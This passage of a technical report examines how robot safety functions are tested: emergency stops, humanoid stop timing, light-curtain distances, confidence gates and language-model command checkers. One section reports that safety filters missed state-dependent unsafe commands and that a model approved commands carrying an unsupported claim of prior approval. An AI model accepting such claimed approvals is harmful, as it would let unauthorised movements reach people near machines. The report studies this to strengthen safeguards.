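On this classification, five of the suite's 19 tests exercise safety-relevant functions: the emergency stop test, the heartbeat test and the three approval tests. Two more exercise confidence gates. The other twelve cover matters such as address formats, logs and permissions. A robot could therefore pass most of the suite without demonstrating any function that the guide treats as safety-relevant.

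A confidence gate becomes safety-relevant if the maker relies on it to protect people, for example by blocking uncertain movements when someone is nearby. The guide applies this only to the part that blocks the command and says that the scoring is never a safety function. But if the model gives a dangerous movement a score of 0.95, a blocking mechanism that works perfectly will let it through. A maker who wants to count the gate as reducing risk in a risk calculation would also need evidence about the scores.

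The entry for user roles is also doubtful. RCAN's reason is that a failure there doesn't directly cause a dangerous movement. But the warehouse robot's arm is allowed to enter a worker's bay once an operator approves. If a software fault gave a guest the same permission, a guest's approval could send the arm into the worker. The guide requires the robot to authenticate whoever approves, so for rule 3 an integrator should treat the role check as part of the safety function. The guide also accepts approval by an operator, while the specification reserves it for owners and creators.

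Some of the guide's requirements would fill gaps in the suite. The maker must be able to simulate a network loss and confirm that the stop begins within the specified time. The maker must also be able to send a safety message while an ordinary command is waiting and confirm that the safety message goes first. If nobody answers an approval request, the action must not proceed. But the guide is informative, so a robot can conform to RCAN without meeting any of these requirements. They bind only makers who want a functional safety certificate. The guide also needs some updating. For example, it uses "SILCL", which IEC has replaced with "maximum SIL".

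RCAN lists the hardware information missing from the specification: its arrangement, failure rates, diagnostic coverage, and the likelihood that one cause disables several parts at once. Without this information, nobody can calculate a PFH. The guide therefore requires makers to combine every safety-relevant function with a validated hardware safety system of at least PL c or SIL 1. If a hazard requires PL d or e, or SIL 2 or 3, RCAN's software stop cannot be the only protection, and the robot needs a hardware interlock.

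The interlock requirement applies to the warehouse robot because its collision hazard was rated SIL 2 and PL d. One solution is a safety-rated scanner with its own output, wired to a relay that cuts motor power when someone is too close. The red button doesn't count as this interlock because somebody has to see the danger and press it. If the hardware system reaches PL e or SIL 3, makers may count the software stop as an additional measure under the guide, provided the two share no software, power supply or signal path.

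RCAN leaves the risk assessment to the robot's maker, which is reasonable because the protocol's designers can't know whether it will control a toy or a forklift. A suite result therefore shows something different from a SIL certificate. It can go into a safety case as evidence for one narrow claim, for example that this version of the software, with these settings, refuses commands during an emergency stop. The maker still has to supply the hazard analysis, the failure rates, the development records, an independent assessment and a description of where the robot will work. OpenCastor, RCAN's reference implementation, has no independent certification under ISO 13849 or IEC 62061.

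### Does a careful process make software fail less often?

Under IEC 61508, a maker who has met all the requirements may claim that the whole function meets its numerical target, even though IEC accepts that nobody can generally quantify systematic failures. Critics have objected to this for more than twenty years.

There is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended software techniques to the failure rates, argued Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*. He gave figures from a real project that followed a SIL 1 process. Its 200,000 lines of new code contained 800 known faults, of which 25 were dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. To turn this into a failure rate, he used a formula for the worst case:

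λ ≤ *N* / (*eT*)

Here λ is the failure rate, *N* the number of remaining faults, *T* the testing time and *e* about 2.718. The formula assumes that conditions of use stay the same and that engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. By this formula, the rate after 1,060 hours of testing could be as high as one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours per dangerous failure. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate was probably pessimistic, but Bishop's most optimistic figure was only 14,000 hours. The system was safe enough for its purpose because other measures dealt with most of its dangerous failures.

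Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, went further and called for abolishing SILs. He cited a study of aircraft software written to the two strictest levels of an aviation standard, which found that the stricter level had no significant effect on the number of defects. The programming language seemed to matter far more, with one defect in every 6 to 60 lines of C and one in every 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed for automatic checking. About 1% of the defects had implications for safety. Thomas also argued that SILs do harm, because targets that nobody can verify encourage engineers to satisfy the standard instead of making the system safe.

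Other critics wanted different evidence or doubted that any would be enough. McDermid's *Software Safety* (2001) discussed the advantages of evidence about the software itself over rules for how to write it. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), which draws on the experience of assessors, argues that there is little hope of determining at delivery whether a system is fit for safe use. Its first users find out through what the paper calls an "unplanned experiment", which better standards could make much cheaper.

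Defenders reply that IEC 61508 never calculates a failure rate from a list of techniques. The mailing-list contributor wrote in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the standard deliberately leaves out such probabilities, and that the general idea behind systematic capability is "sort of right". A team that uses formal checks and a validated compiler will plausibly leave fewer faults than a team that uses neither, but the two sides dispute whether anyone can say how many fewer.

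Railway signalling provides the best field data. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) estimates that SIL 4 equipment on trains and in signal control systems had run for 710 million hours. Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure, but to be cautious he assumed one, which gives an accident rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, most of which don't end in an accident. Operators rarely publish figures for these, so Short used British data on trains passing red signals, which showed about 500 potentially dangerous cases for every resulting accident. If signalling failures follow a similar ratio, dangerous failures occur at a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour.

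That is the range for SIL 2, as Short acknowledges. He had no figures for many types of equipment, and when he guessed at their numbers, the rate fell to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. His data support the view that the railway industry builds very safe equipment, but they are weaker evidence for the SIL techniques, because some of the equipment is older than the standards and Short had no comparison group built with less rigour. The data also come from an industry with decades of experience of the same task, which makers of robots with learned controllers don't yet have.

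Thomas would accept only two kinds of evidence that a system meets a safety requirement: an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing. Conformance testing can sometimes provide a proof. If an analyst has counted the states in the warehouse gate's code and the gate passes a complete test suite, its logic matches its table, however carefully the programmers worked. For that one component, this is stronger evidence than a record of the techniques they used.

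Bishop's figures are also a reason to keep the gate small, because larger programs tend to have more faults. With the same density of dangerous faults as his SIL 1 project, a gate of 2,000 lines would have a 1% to 2% chance of containing one. After 10,000 hours of testing, or about 14 months, his formula would give an upper bound of 4 to 7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That is within the SIL 2 range but above the 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour allowed for this robot's software and hardware together.

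## How is a safe stop demonstrated on a physical robot?

Bishop's formula gives an upper limit on how often faults in the gate's program could cause dangerous failures. But even a faultless gate can only command a stop. Its log may show "braking" even though the wheels locked on a wet patch and the robot slid into a rack. To demonstrate a safe stop, a tester has to measure when and where the robot comes to rest and compare the result with what the designers predicted.

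A tester can check the gate's replies for an exact match with the table of correct replies, but physical motion never matches a prediction exactly. The tester therefore first needs to define how large a difference to accept.

### Agreement within a tolerance

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) proposes a definition of conformance with two tolerances, *τ* for time and *ε* for the measured value, such as position. The tester gives the model and the robot the same starting conditions and inputs and records both runs. The runs agree if, for every point in either record, the other has a point less than *τ* earlier or later whose value differs by less than *ε*. If the tester can observe changes of mode, such as from driving to braking, the two points must also come after the same number of changes. The robot conforms if its runs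 agree with the model's for every starting condition and input, up to a chosen duration and number of mode changes. This is a form of hybrid conformance, so called because it covers both continuous motion and sudden changes of mode. An earlier extension of ioco to physical systems corresponds to setting both tolerances to zero, which no real machine could meet, because clocks drift and models leave out parts of the environment.

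In the designers' model, the warehouse robot starts to brake 0.1 seconds after the scanner detects a rack 0.5 m away, and it stops after 0.43 m. Suppose the real robot brakes just as hard but starts 0.05 seconds late. Its speed follows the predicted curve with a short delay, so a time tolerance of 0.06 seconds covers the difference in speed. But the robot comes to rest 0.05 m beyond the predicted point and stays there, so it conforms only if the distance tolerance is larger than 0.05 m.

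The distance tolerance must also be smaller than the design margin, which is 0.07 m here. With a tolerance of 0.06 m, a conforming robot travels less than 0.50 m and misses the rack, but with a tolerance of 0.10 m, it could hit the rack and still conform.

The tester compares the robot with a model, rather than only checking that it stops before the rack, because specifications leave much of a complex machine's behaviour unstated, according to Abbas and colleagues. A robot could stop in time but swing its arm into the aisle as it brakes, which rule 2 doesn't forbid. Comparing it with the model would reveal the swing if the tester also records the arm. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) instead defines conformance with respect to a requirement, so two systems can conform even if they move in completely different ways. That suits a maker who cares only about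 the stopping point, but the test could miss the arm's swing.

Abbas and colleagues treat conformance testing as a search for a counterexample. Their software runs the model and the implementation side by side, calculates how close the two came to exceeding the tolerances, and uses the result to choose the next input. A single counterexample proves that the implementation does not conform. If the search finds none, the guarantee is only probabilistic. The software can also look for the smallest tolerances that the two systems meet, which the implementer can report as a measured degree of conformance. One of their examples is a computer simulation of an engine's fuel controller. On a real robot, every input tried requires an actual emergency stop, so an implementer would probably search in simulation and repeat the worst cases on the warehouse floor.

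### A range that must contain every run

A model can also predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers assume that the gate reacts within 0.08 to 0.12 seconds and that the brakes slow the robot by 1.4 to 1.6 m/s every second. The robot should then stop from top speed in 0.39 to 0.48 m.

A system's reachable set is the set of all values it can reach at a given moment. A model is reachset conformant if its reachable set contains the real robot's at every moment and in every situation in which the robot may operate. The robot then cannot reach any value that the model cannot. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that a safety property proved for such a model therefore also holds for the robot. If the warehouse model is conformant, the robot always stops at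 least 0.02 m before the rack.

Testers can measure individual runs of the real robot, but not its reachable set. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) therefore concludes that conformance can be checked for the available runs "but not be proven in general". One run outside the range refutes the model. If the robot stops after 0.49 m, it has not touched the rack, but the model was wrong, so the proof built on it no longer applies. Even after a thousand runs inside the range, the next could fall outside it. A finite test suite could prove the gate's logic correct because the gate has few states, but the robot's motion depends on its speed, its load, the floor and the temperature of its brakes. These all vary continuously, so no finite list of runs covers every combination.

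Designers could keep the model from being refuted by making the range very wide. If they allowed for brakes that slow the robot by only 1.2 m/s every second, the model would contain a run of 0.49 m, but it would also predict runs of up to 0.54 m, and they could no longer use it to prove that the robot misses the rack. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) therefore looks for the model with the smallest reachable sets that still enclose all the measurements.

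A measured run can lie inside the range at every moment without matching any single run of the model. In the warehouse model, for example, braking is constant within each run, but a robot whose brakes grip, slip and grip again might still stay within the range. Trace conformance is stricter and requires the model to reproduce each measured run as a whole. A tester needs it for claims about the order of events, such as the claim that the robot does not move again after it has stopped. Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce the machine's internal states. In experiments by Lützow and colleagues on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, models fitted only for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new runs as a whole.

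Measurements can support a statement about probability, though they can't prove conformance. Lützow and colleagues use a program to adjust the width of *d* sources of uncertainty in a given model until the model covers *n* measured runs. On average, the adjusted model covers at least 1 − *d*/(*n* + 1) of new runs. With 200 half-second stretches of data from a KUKA industrial robot and *d* = 7, the formula gives 97%, and the fitted models covered about 98% of new stretches. For a pendulum with *d* = 5, 500 runs are enough to claim at least 95% coverage with very high confidence, and 1,160 are enough for 98%.

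These percentages are far from the rates in functional safety. With the same method and *d* = 5, a tester would need about nine million runs to be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in a million leaves the predicted range. At 30 seconds each, the runs would take almost nine years. The guarantee also requires the test runs to be a random sample of the conditions in which the robot will later work, and Lützow and colleagues state that it does not hold if those conditions change. For example, measurements made with new brakes on a dry laboratory floor would not cover a robot with worn brakes on a wet floor.

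### Stops with and without power

The machinery standard EN 60204-1 divides stops into three categories, depending on when the machine loses power.

| Category | What the machine does | Warehouse robot | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power at once | Stops if springs close its brakes | Falls |
| 1 | Stops under power, then cuts it | Stops and stays put | Stops, then falls unless something holds it |
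| 2 | Stops under power and keeps it on | Stops and stays put | Stands for as long as it can balance |

The warehouse robot's red button triggers a category 0 stop, but the designers still have to check each part of the safe state. The gripper must stay closed on whatever it holds, which a spring or a self-locking screw can ensure without power. A suction gripper would drop the tote if its pump stopped.

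A walking robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its posture, and in the middle of a step it stands on one foot. Without power, its joints give way and it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its safe state is a balanced stance, which requires working motors, sensors and software. Machinery standards, however, assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting hole in certification the "fail-passive gap". A stopped humanoid also needs power until it is released, whereas a wheeled robot stays stopped even with a flat battery.

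### The Siemens humanoid cell

Ding and colleagues work at Siemens, which sells industrial safety controllers. They built a work cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m in which a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot, carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain (a row of light beams that detects anything passing through) guards the open side.

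The stop has three stages. In detection, someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop. In evaluation, a safety-rated controller decides that the robot must stop. In reaction, the controller sends the order over an industrial wireless network, software on the robot receives it, and the robot's balancing software brings it to a standstill. The wireless link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers its messages. Its watchdog timer triggers a stop if no valid message arrives in time. After any stop, the robot must stay still until an operator resets the system by hand.

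Ding and colleagues compare this chain with a published Siemens example in which an emergency stop button cuts power to a conventional machine. Both chains have the same three links, and the example gives a rate of dangerous failures (PFHD) for each link.

| Link | Conventional machine | PFHD | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and button |
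| Evaluation | Safety controller with its inputs and outputs | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller with its inputs |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, onboard computer and balancing software |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |

The conventional chain would fail dangerously about once in 15,500 years of continuous use and qualifies for PL e. The same example includes a calculation under IEC 62061, which gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 9,200 years, and SIL 3. Most of the difference comes from the contactors, whose dangerous failure rate is five times higher in the second calculation although the hardware is identical. The figures therefore depend partly on the method, including its assumptions about how often one cause disables both contactors.

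Contactors are heavy-duty switches. Their makers know how many switching cycles they last, the controller can check whether they have opened, and if one of the pair sticks, the other still cuts the power. The humanoid cell has no contactors because cutting the power would make the robot fall. It relies instead on balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails, how it behaves when something goes wrong, or how many of its faults self-tests would detect. The onboard computer that receives the stop order isn't safety-rated either. Without a failure rate for the balancing software, which is the last link in the stop chain, nobody can calculate one for the whole chain.

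If the first two links matched those in the example, the whole chain would stay within PL e only if the reaction failed dangerously no more than about once in 1,200 years. Ding and colleagues don't estimate how close the balancing software comes to that rate.

Braking too abruptly can tip a humanoid over, so a harder stop isn't always safer. If the order to stop arrives mid-step, the robot has to put its foot down before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues also describe failure of the balancing software during or after a stop as a separate hazard. Until someone can quantify that hazard, they suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and treating faults in the balancing software as fall hazards that need physical protection.

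The paper tentatively classifies the halt as resembling category 1. Category 2 seems a better fit because the robot needs power to stay standing, but EN 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

### Timing the stop

The study divides the time from the interruption of the light curtain to standstill into six parts. It labels each value as specified by a manufacturer, configured by the engineers or measured.

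| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Specified |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, watchdog limit 192 ms | Measured and configured |
| Robot receives the order | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured |

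Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, roughly nine tenths of which is the robot's own stopping time. This total assumes that the wireless message takes 39 ms, but the watchdog tolerates delays of up to 192 ms. A worst case should include the longest delay the system accepts, which raises the total to 1.27 seconds.

The longest stopping time is also a measurement, and the paper doesn't report how many stops it is based on. As with the reachable sets, the next stop could take longer. The measurement method is sound, though, and would also suit the warehouse robot. High-speed video shows when the machine stops moving, and a shared clock aligns the video with the controller's records, so a tester can see whether a slow stop came from the network, the software or the brakes.

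In a second set of tests, Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways: by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the cable behind it and stopping the safety controller. They tried each method three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. RCAN's heartbeat test does not cover this physical result.

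Twelve successes are weak evidence about rare failures. A robot that fell in one out of five such stops would still get through 12 trials without a fall about 7% of the time. The watchdog limit and the longest measured stopping time also add up to about 1.2 seconds, and the slowest trial took slightly longer than that. The difference may be due to rounding or to when the clock started, but the margin is clearly small.

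Ding and colleagues don't claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete system. They present the reference figures as an illustration of the method, and someone would have to recalculate them for this cell's components. Their test plan has eight scenarios, including people crossing the light curtain while the robot is walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. They leave the reliability tests and the measurements of stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

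### From stopping time to distance

ISO 13855 specifies how far a light curtain has to be from the hazard:

*S* = *K* · *T* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance, *K* is the person's approach speed, and *T* is the total time until the machine has stopped. *C* allows for how far a hand could reach through the curtain before the beams detect it. For a walking person, the standard sets *K* at 1,600 mm per second. With *T* = 1.1 seconds, *K* · *T* is 1,760 mm.

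Ding and colleagues calculate *C* as 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If *d* is 14 mm, *C* is zero and the curtain must be 1.76 m from the robot. If *d* is 30 mm, *C* is 128 mm and the distance increases to about 1.89 m.

The paper contains the formula but no distance in millimetres. With *T* = 1.27 seconds, *K* · *T* rises to about 2.03 m. Either result is more than the cell's shorter side of 1.5 m. If the open side is a long one, the curtain would have to stand outside the workspace, with nobody allowed between the two.

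The formula gives a precise distance even if the stopping time is unreliable. Of the 1,760 mm, only about 160 mm comes from the curtain, the controller and the network, which engineers can assess by established methods. The other 1,600 mm depends on how quickly uncertified software stopped the robot in some tests. If an update to that software made the longest stop 0.2 seconds longer, the curtain would be 320 mm too close. The owner should therefore repeat the measurements after every change to the balancing software. Ding and colleagues treat the result as a bound based on the worst measured time, not as a certified distance.

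The formula also assumes that the hazard does not move. A humanoid walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could cover up to another 0.55 m in 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues therefore restrict the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. The distance of about 1.7 m for the warehouse robot and the approaching worker came from the same kind of calculation. In the 0.77 seconds the robot needs to stop, the worker walks 1.23 m and the robot travels 0.43 m.

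### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

Someone can press an emergency stop at any moment, including when the robot cannot stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to recognise such moments on a Unitree G1. They took states from recordings of the robot at work, started a fixed stopping routine from each one in simulation, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. The network learned to predict the outcome from the state. If it predicts that a safe stop is about to become impossible, the robot can stop before then.

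Most failed stops in this task were collisions. The lower body stood still, but the upper body hit something while moving to the stopping posture, because the stopping routine had no information about the surroundings. The predicted risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. A test that checks only whether the robot stays upright would miss these collisions.

On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail. It also raised a false alarm in 30% of the states from which a stop would succeed. The correct answers seem to have come from simulated stops here too, so the figures don't show how often a physical stop would fail. In simulation, the share of dangerous states recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip than the training had covered. More grip makes the robot more likely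 to tip over because its feet can't slide a little during a hard stop.

At the strictest setting in Sun and colleagues' table, the monitor recognised 99.4% of the dangerous states in simulation and raised false alarms in 38% of the safe ones. They argue that an accuracy above 99% fulfils the requirements for SIL 2. This overstates the result, because the limit of one failure in 100 uses applies only to rarely used functions, and a monitor that runs all day must meet a limit on failures per hour. The 99.4% also leaves out failures of the sensors and the computer. The later Siemens study, also co-authored by Ding, Cui and Wang, is more cautious. It accepts that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but states that a data-driven monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

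A second system, described in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), handles cases where it is already too late to stop. It combines a learned stopping routine with two learned estimates of whether the routine will work. If either estimate is unfavourable, the robot switches its joints to damping, so that they resist movement as it falls, instead of trying to stay upright. The stopping routine succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts, which started from poses and speeds recorded from people. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined at higher speeds.

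Long and colleagues report that the combined rule wrongly approved 3.9% of the stops that were going to fail, and that 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If these figures and the 96.4% describe the same runs, the rule also refused about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. Each refusal means a deliberate fall, which may be acceptable in an empty hall but next to a worker can be worse than a slow stop. The threshold should therefore depend on where people are, which neither estimate takes into account.

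### Stopping halfway through a task

Standing still isn't always the best response, even for the warehouse robot, which can do it without power. Suppose the operator approves an arm movement into a worker's bay and withdraws the approval two seconds later, when a heavy tote is half off the shelf. If the arm freezes, the tote is left hanging over the worker. Rule 3 covers refusal before the movement but not during it, and the gate's state table has no input for a withdrawal.

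Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping an action midway can create new risks, so industrial robots need an approved exit state for when they lose authorisation. He distinguishes loss of authorisation from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe but no longer authorised. Existing industrial standards and safety functions may already define suitable exit states, but he advises engineers to check whether they cover every case.

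The warehouse robot's exit has to depend on how far the task has got. Before the gripper closes on the tote, the arm can retreat the way it came. Once the tote is half off the shelf, the arm should probably push it back and then retreat. Once the tote is clear of the bay, the robot can lower it to the floor. An emergency stop must still override all these movements. The same choices arise under RCAN when a control session expires while the arm is moving.

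Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. A tester who always withdraws authorisation at the same few points may never test a short dangerous phase. If the exit goes wrong during 0.4 seconds of an eight-second movement, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 random withdrawals will fall in that phase. He also wants engineers to record how long a withdrawal takes to reach the motors and who approved the exit. For the warehouse robot, the tester should start the clock when the operator presses the button, because the arm keeps moving into the bay until the message arrives.

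## Does a correctly built escalation rule fire when it should?

When an operator withdraws approval, the robot receives a clear signal. For many other escalations, the software must detect from a score or a sensor reading that the robot should stop acting alone. RCAN's confidence tests supply a score of 0.3 instead of getting one from the model, so a pass does not show that the model outputs 0.3 when it is about to make a mistake.

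An escalation has three parts, and each can fail while the other two work. The rule is the comparison, such as "below 0.5, ask a person". The signal is the score or reading that the rule uses. The response is what the person or the simpler safety system then does. Conformance tests can check the rule thoroughly, but they supply the signal themselves and usually end when the request goes out.

A signal can be wrong even if it involves no learned component. The warehouse robot's rule 3 requires approval only if a worker has logged into the bay. If a worker forgets to log in, the arm enters without approval, and the gate still passes every test of rule 3.

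### Thirty commands that pass

Suppose the robot's makers add a fifth rule requiring the gate to escalate any command for which the model reports less than 0.90 confidence that the movement is safe. In an eight-hour shift, the model sends 10,000 commands, and 100 of them are hazardous.

| Model's confidence | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 (escalated) | 70 | 400 | 470 |
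| 0.90 or above (executed) | 30 | 9,500 | 9,530 |

The gate executes 30 hazardous commands, as the rule requires. Every conformance test would still pass after that shift. More tests of the comparison would not help, because the gate made the comparison correctly all 10,000 times.

### Calibration

The obvious remedy is to require accurate confidence scores. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Zollo and Zemel (2025) apply this to robots in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. A robot should complete the task in 80% of the runs for which it reports 80% confidence. In symbols, P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*, where *C* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds. An overconfident model might report 95% and succeed 80% of the time.

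The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the runs into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its success rate, and averages the differences. If half the runs have an average confidence of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.80, and the other half have an average confidence of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.55, the error is 0.10.

Perfect calibration would not have stopped the 30 commands, because the scores also have to separate hazardous commands from harmless ones. About 99.7% of the executed commands were harmless, as were 85% of the escalated ones. A model that reported 0.997 for every command in the first group and 0.85 for every command in the second would be perfectly calibrated, and the gate would still execute the first group and escalate the second. A model that reported 0.99 for every command would also be calibrated, since 99% of all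 the commands were harmless, but the gate would never escalate anything.

Some vision-language-action models choose each part of an action from a fixed list of options called tokens, and assign each option a probability. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get one score. An average can hide low confidence in one part of the action. If six parts have a probability of 0.99 and the gripper command has 0.20, the mean is 0.88, well above the 0.5 minimum in RCAN's tests. Using the lowest value would give 0.20. A specification that sets a minimum confidence should therefore also state how the software calculates the score.

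Zollo and Zemel tested four such models in simulation and found that the scores were too high for some parts of an action and too low for others. They propose a separate correction for each part, fitted to runs with known outcomes. They also had a language model rephrase the instruction, then averaged the scores for all the versions, which consistently reduced the calibration error. They caution that their results may not carry over to other kinds of model or to real robots. Corrections can also go out of date, because neural networks tend to be less well calibrated when their tasks differ from those in training.

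These scores estimate whether the robot will finish its task, not whether it will hurt someone. In the EAST experiments, controllers often finished a task despite breaking a safety requirement, so even a perfectly calibrated success score could be high for those runs.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Many newer models generate continuous movements by a method called flow matching and have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal representation of the images, the instruction and the arm's position to estimate how familiar the current situation is.

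They assign a random string of +1s and −1s to each step of the successful demonstrations, and train a small network to predict the strings. Since the strings follow no pattern, the network can only memorise them. If a situation occurs once, the network can learn its string exactly. If it occurs *n* times with *n* different strings, the best prediction is their average, in which the +1s and −1s mostly cancel. The expected squared size of each number in that average is 1/*n*, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar situation. The network's output also depends on how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after the robot has lifted something. A second step uses labelled successes and failures to convert the result into a probability of success.

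In simulated tasks, handing control to an expert when this probability was low led to more successes than never intervening. The method assumes that a familiar situation is more likely to end well. This is reasonable for predicting whether the robot will drop a tote, but less so for predicting harm. The camera image may look familiar even when a worker is kneeling behind a stack of totes. A new poster on the wall could also make a harmless scene look unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem for general-purpose models, which constantly meet new scenes and instructions.

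Other detectors follow the robot over several moments. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, which looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row combined with high uncertainty about the next actions. It ignores brief surprises because recent models can often recover from them. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive chunks of actions are consistent. It also checks the robot's progress by having a vision-language model answer questions about a video of the robot.

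*ActProbe* (2026) presents a detector that needs only the robot's actions as input. It measures how much consecutive action chunks disagree and how large the movements in the current chunk are. This would suit the warehouse robot, because its gate already receives the commands and could calculate both measures on its own computer. ActProbe raised alarms before the failures were visible. On unfamiliar tasks, its early-detection ROC-AUC was 9.0% higher than that of the methods it was compared with. ROC-AUC is the chance that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one.

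That figure is useful for choosing between detectors, but the robot's maker needs to know what share of hazardous commands the gate misses at the threshold it uses. Erratic movement is also an imperfect sign of danger. A model with two equally good routes round a rack may switch between them, and FIPER's measure of uncertainty is designed to allow for such choices. A smooth, purposeful reach into an occupied bay might not trigger any of these detectors.

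### Information that the checker never receives

A checker can also fail because it lacks the facts it needs. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, study language models that allow or deny commands to industrial machines. The command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when the light curtain is clear and unsafe when someone is interrupting the beams, but the text is the same in both cases.

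Text alone is not enough to judge a command when the same text appears in both a safe case and an unsafe one. A checker that always gives the same answer to the same text will be wrong in one of the two cases. Guessing doesn't help, because a checker that allows the command with probability *q* is right with probability *q* in the safe case and 1 − *q* in the unsafe case. On average it still gets exactly one of the two right, however capable the model is.

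Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of this kind for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of them, the two cases differ in only one value. For example, switching on the heater is safe at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. Four language models judged each case under three conditions: with the command alone, with the safety rules added, and with both the rules and the machine's current state. Each judgement was the most frequent answer from five attempts, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both cases right.

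| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three correct pairs without state were luck, because the model received identical text for both cases and its answers varied between attempts. When Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in each pair, the models correctly reversed both answers in 4, 14, 1 and 11 pairs, in the order of the table. Three of the models were therefore responding to the values themselves in at least some pairs.

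Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. Neither could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, and their ranking would have reversed if most of the cases had been safe.

State is necessary but not sufficient, since Llama 3.1 denied 94% of the cases even with it and got no pair right. A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 right. The same rules had defined the correct answers, so this result only confirms that the information was enough. It is still a good reason to leave such decisions to ordinary code in the warehouse robot's gate.

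The test is small, and only the filling station's rules came from a real controller. No machine carried out any command, and the state values were always complete and up to date. The four models are also small by 2026 standards. Larger models might make better use of the state, but they would still be limited by judging from text alone.

That limit also applies to filters that scan commands for harmful wording. One such filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. Another ten commands included an unsupported claim that someone had already approved them. Mistral 7B allowed all ten when it had only the text, and nine when it also had the rules. The gate therefore has to receive approvals through a channel that verifies the sender, not in the text of the command.

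A conformance suite would benefit from paired tests. A tester could tell the warehouse robot to take a tote from bay 4, first with nobody in the bay and then with a worker logged in. The robot would pass only if it carried out the first command and asked for approval of the second. In a third test, the worker should log in after the gate has checked the command but before the arm moves. Taukoor and colleagues point out that a real system must prevent such changes from invalidating a decision.

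### The Cruise collision

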